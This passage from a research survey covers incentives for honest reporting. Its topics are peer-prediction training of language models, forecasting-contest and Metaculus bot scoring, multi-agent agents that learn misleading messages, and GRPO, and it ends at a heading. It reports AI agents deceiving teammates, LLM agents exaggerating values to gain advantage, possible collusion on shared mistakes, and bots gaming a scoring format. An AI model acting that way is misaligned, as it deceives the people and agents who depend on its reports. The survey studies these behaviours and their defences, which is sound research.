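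The proof that the judges converge to honesty also assumes that they start near it and stay within a limited distance of it, and that their errors are independent given the true answer. Chen and colleagues justify the independence assumption by noting that the models run separately, but models that run separately can still have learned the same misconception. One of the judges, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is the same model as the generator, and another is a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

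### A small model as the scorekeeper

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend peer prediction to long written answers, where exact matches are rare. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer, both before and after reading another participant's answer. The second participant earns

log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

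A participant scores higher when its answer helps the expert predict another participant's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it does not need to know which answer is right.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then ranked answers by peer score and trained the model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the higher-ranked answer in each. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on the direct judgements of a model with 7 billion parameters. The ranked answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, only one of which was instructed to deceive, so the experiment shows what happens when most peers are honest.

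Another test varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher than deceptive ones when only one participant deceived, but lower when two or three did. Deceptive answers resemble one another, so one can help the expert predict the others.

With a smaller expert of 360 million parameters, the scores favoured honest participants even when half the group deceived, but results were mixed when three of the four did. Qiu and colleagues also calculated how each participant's score would change if that participant alone switched between honesty and deception, which is a better test of individual incentives. On average, honesty scored higher in every mix of honest and deceptive participants. This does not rule out joint deception, and Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems do not cover collusion.

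They suggest that small experts work better because these models cannot solve the questions themselves and must rely on the answer they read. The same pattern appeared when participants came from different model families and when one participant had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback. But the scores are a weak guide to whether a particular answer is right. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with one of 3 billion and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Simply asking the largest expert to judge the answers gave 0.24. Averages over whole subjects did better, with a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, but the figure for general knowledge was −0.56.

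### Can every agent earn a reward for the same mistake?

Peer prediction can reward agents for honest reports that are wrong. The payment depends only on the reports, so it is the same whether the shared answer is true or false. If all the agents sincerely believe a common misconception, they still have an incentive to report it honestly, and the organiser pays them for agreeing.

An agent can also score higher by copying its peer's mistakes than by reporting honestly. Suppose an agent always knows the right answer, while its peer is right 80% of the time. "Yes" and "no" are each correct half the time, and the peer says each half the time. If the agent is honest, it matches the peer on 80% of tasks and scores 0.3 under Correlated Agreement. If it can also tell when the peer will be wrong, it can copy the mistakes, match every time and score 0.5. The proofs don't cover this case because they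 treat an agent's private information as a single answer that it can report or distort.

Qiu and colleagues observe that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. In their method, an ideal expert could likewise infer the mistake from the correct answer, so the stronger model would not need to report the mistake to score well. An expert with 135 million parameters may well miss that inference, in which case the mistaken answer would be more useful to it than the correct one. Using participants from different model families reduces similarities in style but does not guarantee different errors, since the models may have learned from much of the same text.

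In 2016, Gao and others suggested remedying this by checking a random fraction of reports against the truth. In the example, an agent that copies its peer's mistakes gains 0.2 points per unchecked task and gives up 0.2 correct answers per checked task. If the organiser checks 10% of tasks, each correct answer on a checked task must earn more than nine times as much as a point on an unchecked one for honesty to earn more than copying. If he checks half, it only has to earn slightly more than a point. He also has to be able to find the right answers for the tasks he checks, and agents must be unable to tell which tasks those are. Otherwise they can answer honestly on the checked tasks and copy on the rest.

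## What forecasting contests and platforms show

Because forecasting contests rarely reveal what forecasters believed, much of the published evidence consists of calculations of what they could gain by misreporting. One exception is a 2017 basketball contest whose winner explained how he chose his entry.

### A winner who optimised for the prize

Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the US men's college basketball tournament. Contestants give a probability for every possible pairing of the 68 teams and may submit two entries. In 2017 the five best scores won prizes. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* describes how its employee Andrew Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors by forecasting both the games and his competitors' guesses.

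Landgraf described his method in an interview excerpted in the blog post *Wisdom of Week 20* (2017). He built one model of the games and another of his rivals' entries, then used them to simulate the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times. He drew many pairs of entries from the range of probabilities consistent with his model of the games, and chose the pair that most often reached the top five. He estimated that his best forecast would have given him a 15% chance of a prize, and that the chosen pair raised it to 25%.

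This is direct evidence that a contestant knew his best forecast and deliberately submitted something else, but weaker evidence of how much he gained. Some of the increase from 15% to 25% may come from having two different entries, which would help even an honest contestant. His win is also weak evidence about the method, since by his own estimate he would miss the prizes three times in four. When he entered again in 2018, with a colleague helping to improve the optimisation, he estimated his chance of a top-three prize at about 4%.

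Landgraf was probably not the only contestant to gamble. In slides about the 2015 contest, Arfa (2015), who finished 79th of 341, advised contestants to "gamble more" by adjusting their forecasts for a few games by hand. Arfa wrote that most of the top and bottom teams had done this. Gambling should produce that pattern, because it moves some contestants up and others down. However, Arfa's slide does not include a count of the teams that gambled.

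### What a perfect forecaster could gain

Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate the incentive to distort forecasts. In their main example, contestants answer five questions about unknown quantities by submitting a probability distribution for each. One contestant, who wants to finish in the top three, knows the exact distribution each answer will be drawn from. Thirty rivals estimate these distributions with errors.

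| What the perfect forecaster submits | Chance of reaching the top three |
|---|---|
| The true distribution every time | 13.46% |
| One distorted answer | 16.2% |
| Two distorted answers | 17.3% |

Luck matters a great deal in such a short contest. A contestant picked at random would reach the top three 9.7% of the time, and perfect knowledge raises that chance by less than four percentage points. Distorting one answer raises it by almost three more.

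The simulation ran 5,000 times for each distortion, so each figure has a typical error of about half a percentage point. The gain from distorting one answer is therefore probably real, but the further gain from distorting a second could be noise. Sempere and Lawsen also report the best of many distortions they tried, which tends to overstate the gain.

The incentive to distort a single answer shrinks markedly after about ten questions, because each answer then contributes less to the total score. Longer contests can still favour less accurate forecasters. In another simulation, with 100 contestants and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time. Several groups whose distributions were centred in slightly the wrong place did so about 15% of the time, because their scores varied more.

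Sempere and Lawsen found a similar result for yes-or-no questions in a simulation with ten questions and four kinds of forecaster. Skilled forecasters reached the top five most often when they changed their answer closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. If the true probability is 50%, this gamble improves the Brier score by 0.25 half the time and worsens it by 0.75 the other half. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached the top five least often, behind even the unskilled ones.

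These simulations show that forecasters can gain from distortion when their rivals behave in a fixed way. They don't show how often people distort their forecasts, or whether they could find the right distortion without knowing how their rivals forecast.

### Strange forecasts can have other causes

A platform can also reward misreporting by accident, even without competition for rank. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in Good Judgment Open's scoring rule, which averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the time a question was open. Early forecasts therefore made up the whole score if the event happened early and closed the question, but only a small part if it did not happen.

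Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. The forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore does best by reporting 74% early on.

Sempere and Lawsen judged that the crowd's early forecasts on one real question, whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, were too high, which is what this incentive would produce. They don't think forecasters did this deliberately. Forecasters might have overestimated the chance, or learned from their scores that high early forecasts did well. The company behind the platform told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and used a proper scoring rule on its in-house platform.

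According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus, another forecasting platform, avoids the problem by giving a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date, and including those days in the average. Each day then has the same weight no matter when the question resolves.

One forecaster stated his motive in a comment on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook for antitrust violations by January 2025. He wrote that a positive outcome would earn him a lot of points, while a negative outcome would probably come only after several years, when he would no longer care about his score. Sempere and Lawsen conclude that he had stopped reporting his true probability. His comment is about when he would lose points, so it is not evidence that rivalry causes misreporting.

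### Information that forecasters keep to themselves

A forecaster can also report honestly but hide her reasons from rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus left comments on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%.

A top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that "it's better for me not to share."

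Comment rates cannot prove why forecasters withhold explanations, since writing them also takes time. The forecasters who commented on 60% and 0.7% of questions were on the same leaderboard, so the incentive cannot explain the difference between them. A better test would compare how often the same people comment on similar questions in contests with and without prizes.

Misleading information is harder to find on forecasting platforms, and Sempere and Lawsen did not consider it an urgent problem, but they describe fake polls that confused bettors on PredictIt, a political betting market. In 2017 a group called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet paying $1 if Stabenow won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. Someone who expected the fall could have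 profited, but the political scientist Michael McDonald thought the poll was probably meant mainly to fool the press.

Organisers can pay forecasters directly for sharing information, or require them to share it. The Metaculus Cup, a contest for human forecasters, divides a separate prize pool among the ten best comments. Metaculus' 2026 tournament for AI systems requires an explanation with every forecast, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, but an entrant can meet that requirement without revealing the insight that mattered.

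Sempere and Lawsen also suggest rewarding each forecaster for both her own score and the crowd's. This gives her a reason to help others, but if her report has much weight in the crowd's forecast, she may exaggerate, as in the earlier team-total example. In a crowd of a hundred, the distortion would be tiny because her report would barely move the average.

### When exaggeration improves the average

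Witkowski and colleagues describe a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and colleagues in which competing forecasters share some public information and each also has private information. In this model, a simple average of their gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones.

For example, suppose ten forecasters estimate a company's sales. They have all seen the same public estimate, and each also has a private one. The errors in these eleven estimates are independent and have a variance of 1. An honest forecaster gives her two estimates equal weight. Now suppose competition leads her to put only 30% of the weight on the public estimate, to stand out.

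| Weight on the public estimate | Error variance of one forecast | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| 30% (exaggerated) | 0.58 | 0.139 |

Each exaggerated forecast is less accurate than an honest one, but the average of the exaggerated forecasts is much more accurate. Averaging reduces the private errors but not the public error, which every forecast shares. Honest forecasts give the public estimate half the weight, but in the average it should get only one eleventh.

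Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports. In the example, an organiser who knows the public estimate P and the average honest forecast H can calculate (20H − 9P)/11, which gives all eleven estimates equal weight and lowers the error variance to 0.091. If she applied the same formula to the exaggerated forecasts, the variance would be 0.236, worse than simply averaging them. She could correct for the exaggeration if she knew its size, but that depends on how much each forecaster wants to win.

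A common way to combine probability forecasts is to average them and then push the result away from 50%. The team that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, used this method, and might have raised an average of 70% to 85%. This helps when forecasters have different evidence and each is too cautious alone. If they have already exaggerated to beat one another, the adjustment may make the combined forecast too extreme. Sempere and Lawsen say the tournament's improper scoring rule may also have rewarded some of this adjustment, although they think the effect was small.

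### How tournaments pay AI forecasters

Metaculus runs the main tournaments covered here. Metaculus (2026) announced that it would run a $50,000 contest for forecasting programs, or bots, three times a year, with 300 to 500 questions each time. It also runs a $1,000 contest called MiniBench every two weeks, with about 60 questions. By default, its contests pay entrants by their share of the score, with no fixed sum for finishing first.

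A bot's peer score on each question is 100 times the difference between its log score and the average log score of the other bots. Metaculus adds up each bot's peer scores, squares the total, and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares. A bot with a negative total receives nothing.

An earlier Metaculus contest for people, Forecasting AI Progress, paid by rank. For its largest prize, Metaculus set fixed payments ranging from $7,500 for first place to $1,500 for fifth, a fivefold difference. The current formula bases payments on the gaps between scores. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* lists totals of 5,442 for the first-place bot and 3,750 for the tenth in spring 2026, which would make the first bot's prize about 2.1 times the tenth's.

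Metaculus considered paying forecasters in direct proportion to their total scores but found that this spread the money too thinly, according to Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*. Paying in proportion to the square of total scores would, on average, have given the best forecaster in past tournaments 21% of the money and the top ten 73%. In spring 2026, 37 of the 133 participating bot owners won something, according to Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*.

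Squaring the total makes the rule slightly improper. An extra point adds more to the prize when the total is high, so a gamble can be worth taking even if it loses points on average. Suppose a bot believes an event has probability 0.8 and all the others report 0.7. Let m be the total it expects from its other questions, and let s₁ and s₀ be its points on this question if the event happens or does not. If the questions are independent and the bot ignores its effect on the others' totals, its best report r satisfies

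r/(1 − r) = 4 × (m + s₁)/(m + s₀),

where 4 is the odds that match its belief.

| Total expected from other questions | Best report, when the belief is 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.845 |
| 1,000 | 0.810 |
| 5,000 | 0.802 |

The first row assumes that the bot's total will certainly stay positive. A leading bot in a long tournament has almost no reason to exaggerate. This fits Metaculus's description of the rule as "essentially proper" given enough independent questions. A bot has more reason to move away from the crowd if its total is low or if it competes in MiniBench, where even the spring winner's average of about 19 points per question would add up to only about 1,100.

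Metaculus also no longer pays prizes below $50. That minimum is 0.1% of the prize money in a $50,000 contest, but it would be 5% in MiniBench if the same rule applies there. A bot just short of that share would receive nothing, so it might gain by gambling.

None of these rules pays by team. Metaculus (2025) bars team accounts unless a contest permits them, and the 2026 bot tournament allows each user one prize-eligible bot. The results compare a "team" of ten bots with a team of professional forecasters, but Metaculus forms the bot team afterwards by merging the ten bots' forecasts. The bots can't see one another's forecasts when making their own, so they have little opportunity to influence a rival's report.

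The limited evidence on the bots' behaviour shows no sign of widespread exaggeration. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, in a survey of the fall 2025 contest, winners who capped their bots' most extreme probabilities tended to do better than other winners (a correlation of 0.48). This is only a correlation, and the respondents described their own methods. In the spring 2026 survey, no feature had a statistically significant link to performance once Metaculus adjusted for the 33 tests it ran.

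Some bot makers exploited the scoring of numerical questions. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, their bots put narrow spikes of probability on the whole numbers and almost none between them. Metaculus says this inflated their scores without showing better forecasting, and it changed the affected questions to a format that removes the advantage. The spikes were not necessarily dishonest, since the answer could not fall between whole numbers.

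### Separating opponents from rivals

Rewarding rank creates a further problem when contestants can affect one another's results, because harming an opponent can help as much as doing well. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld considers contests in which programs play games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a program can secretly make its opponent lose 100 points. It gains nothing by doing this if its reward depends only on its own points. If its reward depends on rank, however, the loss may drop the opponent below it, so it might cause the loss even if that meant giving up a few of its own points.

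Oesterheld's solution is to divide the programs into two pools. Each program plays only against programs in the other pool, and the organiser ranks it only against programs in its own. A program therefore can't improve its rank by harming an opponent.

The same idea could help when agents give one another advice. In the earlier example of a rival who listens, an agent that believed 0.80 did best by reporting 0.70. If the organiser compared the agent only with others that never saw its report, the agent would do best by reporting 0.80. This fix works for a relative reward, but a prize for the top rank would still encourage gambling.

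The split makes a program's average result a noisier measure of its quality, because with 40 contestants each program meets 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also publish a combined ranking, and contestants who cared about it would again have a reason to harm their opponents. The organiser could make a combined ranking harder to produce by publishing only the order within each pool, but readers could not then tell a narrow win from a large one.

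Oesterheld proposes the design but reports no trial of it. He guesses that spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma contests, where players have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves, and that it could matter more in complex games. Spite also matters more when there are few contestants, since a randomly chosen opponent is then more likely to be a serious rival.

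## Simulations of agents that learn what to tell each other

An experimenter running a simulation can record both what an agent observed and what it told the others, which the organiser of a forecasting contest cannot do. Many simulations use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents act in a shared environment and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Each agent sees only part of the environment but can send signals to the others. The signals are random at first, and the agents gradually adjust both what they send and how they respond.

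Nobody tells these agents to lie, so if they learn to mislead one another, the reward is the most likely cause. But it can be hard to tell whether a signal is misleading, because signals mean nothing until agents use them consistently. For example, a flash of blue light can mean "food here" only if robots tend to flash near food.

### One self-interested agent on a team's channel

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) deals with this problem by first training a cooperative team to maximise the sum of its members' rewards, which gives the messages a meaning. The messages are lists of numbers that each agent's network computes from what the agent sees, and any agent close enough receives them. Once the team is trained, Blumenkamp and Prorok freeze its networks and replace one member with a newcomer that learns to maximise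 only its own reward. Finally, they let the team resume training.

In the coverage task, six agents explore a map and earn a point for each cell that no agent has visited. In the split version, they earn points only in the right half of the map, which they must enter through a single gap. In path planning, sixteen agents travel to separate goals in a warehouse where only one agent fits in each cell. They earn a point for every time step they spend at their own goal, up to 50.

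| Average reward per agent | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Team, with a newcomer that can't send messages | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Team, with a newcomer that can | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Newcomer that can't send messages | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Newcomer that can | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |

The newcomer earned more than twice as much when it could send messages, and those messages caused most of the team's loss. That loss could be much larger than the newcomer's gain. In path planning, the newcomer spent about 20 more steps at its goal when it could send messages, while each of its fifteen teammates spent about 19 fewer.

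Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct the team members' observations from their messages. When they applied it to the newcomer's messages, it produced false maps and goals. Even if the newcomer had only invented a different code, its teammates' networks were frozen and still interpreted messages by the old one. In the coverage tasks, the teammates' estimates of which cells the group had visited also became wrong.

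The misleading messages depended on competition for the same cells. In another test, a wall that let messages through separated the newcomer from its teammates, and each side had its own cells to visit. The newcomer's messages made no difference to performance. This fits the rule from the proofs that an agent gains nothing by misreporting if its report can't affect its payment.

The experiment gave the newcomer several advantages. Its training method directly calculated how its messages would change the teammates' choices, which an outsider could not do without access to their networks. It also trained for between two and seven and a half times as many steps as the team had, while the team could not adapt. Blumenkamp and Prorok compared its learned messages with silence, not with honest messages, so the gain from lying could be larger or smaller than their figures by an unknown amount.

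When the team resumed training, its average reward recovered to 60.8, 50.8 and 27.1 in the three tasks. The newcomer's average reward fell to 32.9, 10.4 and 5.6, less than it had earned without sending messages. The misleading messages therefore worked only on agents that had never encountered them. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not determine what happens when both sides keep learning, so the experiment does not establish an equilibrium.

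### Robots that evolve signals of light

Earlier experiments with evolving robots had varied the reward more systematically. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) simulated 100 colonies of ten robots. Each robot searched an arena for food and avoided poison. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots could also switch on a blue light without penalty. A robot that revealed the food helped its colony but risked losing its own place at the food, because only eight robots could feed at once.

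A neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot, and the robot's artificial genes set the strength of those connections. The genes started random and evolved for 500 generations. Floreano and colleagues varied which robots shared an arena and which reproduced. Each colony consisted of either ten genetically identical robots or ten unrelated ones. The parents of the next generation were either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times for each combination.

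| | Best individuals reproduce | Best colonies reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Identical robots | Signals helped the colony | Signals helped the colony |
| Unrelated robots | Signals misled others and harmed the colony | Signals helped the colony |

Only unrelated robots under individual selection evolved misleading signals. They tended to emit light far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 runs other robots still moved towards the light. Their colonies found less food than similar colonies with the lights disabled. Genetically identical robots had no incentive to mislead each other, even under individual selection, because any robot they misled would carry the same genes.

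Rank alone doesn't explain the misleading signals, even though individual selection resembles a prize for rank. Each robot competed for a place among the best 200 of 1,000, but only nine of its 999 rivals shared its arena, so harming those nine would barely improve its rank. A robot that kept them away benefited mainly from having more room at the food.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots kept approaching a misleading light because the light had been useful at first. Robots initially flashed at random, and since they gathered at the food, more light came from there. Others evolved to approach the light, which then made it worthwhile to flash away from the food.

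Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this explanation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, using only unrelated robots under individual selection. When they forced the robots to flash at random, light near the food became a useful clue, and robots evolved to approach it. When flashing could evolve, the information that light provided about the food peaked at generation 16, then fell sharply as robots evolved to keep their lights off while feeding.

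However, the robots' light never stopped carrying information about where the food was. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near food, but 11.2% flashed there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that as light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by revealing the food. Lowering the mutation rate a hundredfold reduced flashing near food by a third, but the light remained equally informative because more robots gathered near the food.

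### Bargaining with invented symbols

The robots' shared interests came from their genes or from selection by colony. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) changed the reward directly. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each privately knew how much each item was worth to it. They took turns making proposals, and either could accept the other's latest one. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

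Some pairs could see each other's proposals, while others could send only strings of symbols with no initial meaning. In one condition each agent received the value of its own items, and in the other both received the sum of both agents' values, which is a team-total reward. The table shows the total value the pairs achieved as a fraction of the best possible.

| Reward | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
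|---|---|---|---|
| Own items | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Sum of both | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Sending symbols helped only the agents that shared a reward. Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the agents' private values from their symbols. When the agents shared a reward, the classifiers predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With separate rewards, accuracy was only 25%, and the agents mostly repeated a single symbol.

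Under the shared reward, the pair settled into the roles of speaker and listener. The second agent revealed its values, and the first used them to work out the best division. The classifiers therefore guessed the first agent's values correctly only 26% of the time, which suggests that an agent may be cooperating fully even when it reveals nothing.

Accepting a proposal committed both agents to the division, and self-interested agents that could see proposals learned to compromise. Their symbols, however, did not commit them to any action. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes similar failures of cheap talk in other games between self-interested learners.

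*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) showed that agents can learn to communicate even when their interests only partly match. In its game, a sender and a receiver each have a target on a circle, and the conflict between them is the angle between their targets, from 0° to 180°. The receiver chooses a point, and each agent wants that point to be close to its own target. Only the sender knows where the targets are. Without a message, the point is 90° from each target on average. If the targets are 60° apart, the distances from a point between them add up to only 60°, so both agents can gain from communicating. If the targets are 180° apart, the two distances always add up to 180°, so one agent can gain only at the other's expense.

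The agents learned to communicate in partly competitive games, and communicated more when their interests were closer. The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which a message changes the receiver's choice in a way that benefits the sender but harms the receiver. In the circle example, a receiver that ends up more than 90° from its target on average would do better to ignore the messages.

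The effect of competition also depends on who receives the messages. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020), competition between teams made the messages teammates sent each other more informative. Teammates had no reason to mislead one another because they won or lost together.

### Failure to communicate or strategic misreporting

An agent that always sends the same symbol may have learned that information helps its rival, or it may never have learned to communicate. Even agents with identical interests can get stuck in the uninformative equilibrium described earlier, which *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (2012) calls "babbling".

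A shared reward removes the motive to mislead, but agents may still fail to learn, partly because a shared reward adds noise. Such a failure probably occurred in Cao and colleagues' simulations, where agents with a shared reward scored 0.99 with symbols alone but only 0.92 when they could also see proposals. The extra information can't have made the best possible division worse. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents settled on using proposals and never learned to use the symbols well.

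In the robot experiments, unrelated robots with disabled lights performed worst when selection acted on whole colonies. Whether a robot passed on its genes depended on how well its colony did, so poor foragers in good colonies could reproduce and excellent foragers in bad colonies could not. With working lights, these robots still evolved useful signals, so the weaker link between a robot's own foraging and its reproduction slowed improvement but did not make deception worthwhile.

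An experimenter could separate the two explanations by helping agents learn to communicate early in training and then removing the help. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues made communication easier to learn by encouraging messages that vary with what the sender sees and actions that vary with what the receiver hears. If self-interested agents learned to communicate with such help and stopped after it was removed, a failure to learn would be an unlikely explanation. Blumenkamp and Prorok's design has a similar advantage because the team had already learned to communicate before the newcomer's reward changed.

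Measuring the information in messages does not show whether they affect the agents that receive them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reports agents whose messages revealed the sender's next action but had no effect on other agents. Experimenters can detect this by blocking or scrambling the messages and checking whether the receivers behave differently.

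Low information is also an unreliable sign of lying. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) measured how much language-model agents' messages revealed about whether they would cooperate. Two assigned personas scored about 0.5 bits and a third scored 0.02. The paper treats a score near zero as a sign of lying. The messages support that reading here, since the third persona mostly promised to cooperate regardless of what it did next. But an agent that sent random words would also score near zero. An agent that cooperated half the time and always announced the opposite of what it would do would score the maximum of one bit, because its messages would perfectly predict its actions.

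*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) cites Bond and Robinson's definition of deception as false communication that benefits the communicator. Falsehood and benefit need separate tests. An experimenter can test for falsehood by comparing the message, as the receiver interprets it, with what the sender saw. She can test for benefit by replaying the same situations with an honest message in place of the false one and comparing the sender's rewards. If honesty would have earned the sender as much or more, the false message probably resulted from a failure to learn.

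The first test is easier when agents communicate in words or numbers with a fixed meaning. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one language-model agent knew the true values of several cells and reported them to a second agent, which chose cells first. The average misreport rate was 56.2%. The first agent exaggerated the value of poor cells, and when the second agent took them, the first could take the good ones later. This pattern of choices is evidence that the false reports benefited the sender and were not just copying errors.

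### Truthful self-play

An experimenter can add a separate reward for honest messages instead of sharing all rewards. *Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2021) does this in self-play, where agents train by interacting with copies of the same network. It uses peer prediction, in which agents transfer reward to one another based on how well their messages predict the receivers' actions. These transfers sum to zero, so they change how much reward each agent gets but not the total.

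A sender's score is the log of the probability that the agents' shared policy would choose the receiver's action given only the message. Suppose a road is blocked, and the policy stops with probability 0.9 after the message "blocked" but only 0.1 after "clear". If the receiver sees the obstacle and stops, the honest message scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 and the false one scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. The score can be computed without the sender knowing what the receiver can see or anyone checking the road.

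The score loses this advantage when the receiver depends entirely on the message. A receiver that can't see the road stops 90% of the time after "blocked" and drives on 90% of the time after "clear". Both messages then have an expected score of −0.33, even though one could cause a crash. The receiver's action is useful evidence about a message only to the extent that the receiver has other information.

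Ohsawa proves that truthful messages lead to the best total reward when the agents' rewards are symmetric, meaning that if two agents swapped places, they would also swap rewards. This condition excludes many conflicts, such as one between a buyer and a seller. Ohsawa also reports that the proposed method performed best among those compared in predator–prey, traffic and StarCraft tasks with up to 20 agents. These results are evidence of better coordination but only indirect evidence of honesty, because an added reward can also help agents learn to communicate at all.

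Peer prediction usually requires participants to start from the same expectations, which copies of one network do automatically. Qiu and colleagues, who used peer prediction to train language models, call this requirement the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. They prove that a sufficiently large and diverse pool of participants makes it unnecessary.

### Defences that change how agents listen

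A receiver can also protect itself without changing the sender's reward. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023), each agent works out what it would do if another agent's message were true. Suppose an agent reports that it has already explored a corridor and then walks into it. The receiver uses its own estimates of the value of each action to calculate how bad that move would be if the report were true. If the move looks bad enough, the receiver treats it as inconsistent with the report and trusts the sender less.

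Piazza and Behzadan tested this defence on the coverage task with three cooperative agents and one self-interested one. It protected coverage about as well as a filter trained to recognise unusual messages did under ideal conditions. The defence requires no extra training, and the filter stopped working once the team had adapted its messages to the self-interested agent.

The method requires messages that contain readable observations, an independent check on each agent's position, and agents that would all act alike in the same situation. An honest agent with different abilities might therefore look like a liar. A dishonest agent can avoid suspicion by acting as if its lie were true, but that often means giving up what it lied to get. For example, an agent that claims to have explored a corridor can't then collect the points inside without raising suspicion.

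Agents' actions can reveal conflicting objectives that their messages do not. *Even More Deception* (2026) studied language-model agents in social deduction games, where players try to work out one another's hidden roles. Conflicting objectives changed the agents' strategies and the results, but were hard to detect from what the agents said in public.

In *The Power in Communication*, Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024) train agents to depend less on messages. They define a sender's power as how much a receiver's expected reward would fall if the sender replaced its actual message with the most harmful one it could have sent. Training then penalises strategies that give others too much power.

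For example, a strategy that trusts every message might earn 10 points when messages are honest and 2 when they are as harmful as possible. A strategy that checks messages first might earn 8 and 7 in the same two cases. If the penalty is λ times the difference between a strategy's two scores, trusting scores 10 − 8λ and checking scores 8 − λ, so the agent starts checking when λ exceeds 2/7. Checking earns two fewer points when messages are honest but five more in the worst case. Piazza and colleagues note that the method works only if the task allows an acceptable alternative to relying on messages.

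Giving an agent's report less weight can reduce its incentive to lie as well as the damage from its lies, but this depends on the reward. In the earlier example of a teammate who listens, reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 halves the agent's best understatement under a relative reward. Under a team-total reward, reducing the weight from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the agent's best exaggeration four times as large. Giving reports less weight to guard against rivals can therefore give cooperative teammates a reason to exaggerate more.

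## Training experiments that score a model's answers against each other

Reports can also compete with each other when a developer trains a single language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest. Developers now use it widely to train models to reason.

The "group" is several answers that one model generates to the same prompt. The model generates each answer without access to the others, and it is not told that it is in a competition. If its reports become less accurate, it has learned a distorted way of reporting, but this is not evidence that it intends to mislead anyone.

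### How GRPO uses the group

Suppose the model gives G answers, with rewards r₁ to r_G. In the standard form of GRPO, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The mean shows how well the model usually does on this prompt, so an answer earns credit only for doing better than usual. An older method, PPO, instead trains a second network to estimate the model's usual score, which takes more computation.

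Subtracting the group's mean reward turns an individual reward into a relative one. As with relative rewards for forecasters, this is harmless if an answer cannot affect the other answers' scores. The only complication is that the mean includes the answer's own reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) prove in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this multiplies the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of answers in the group. With four answers, the model takes steps in the same direction but three quarters as large.

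Dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction. Contests that divide each score by the sum of all scores have a similar problem, because in both cases the size of the divisor depends on the outcome.

### Overconfidence under an honest score

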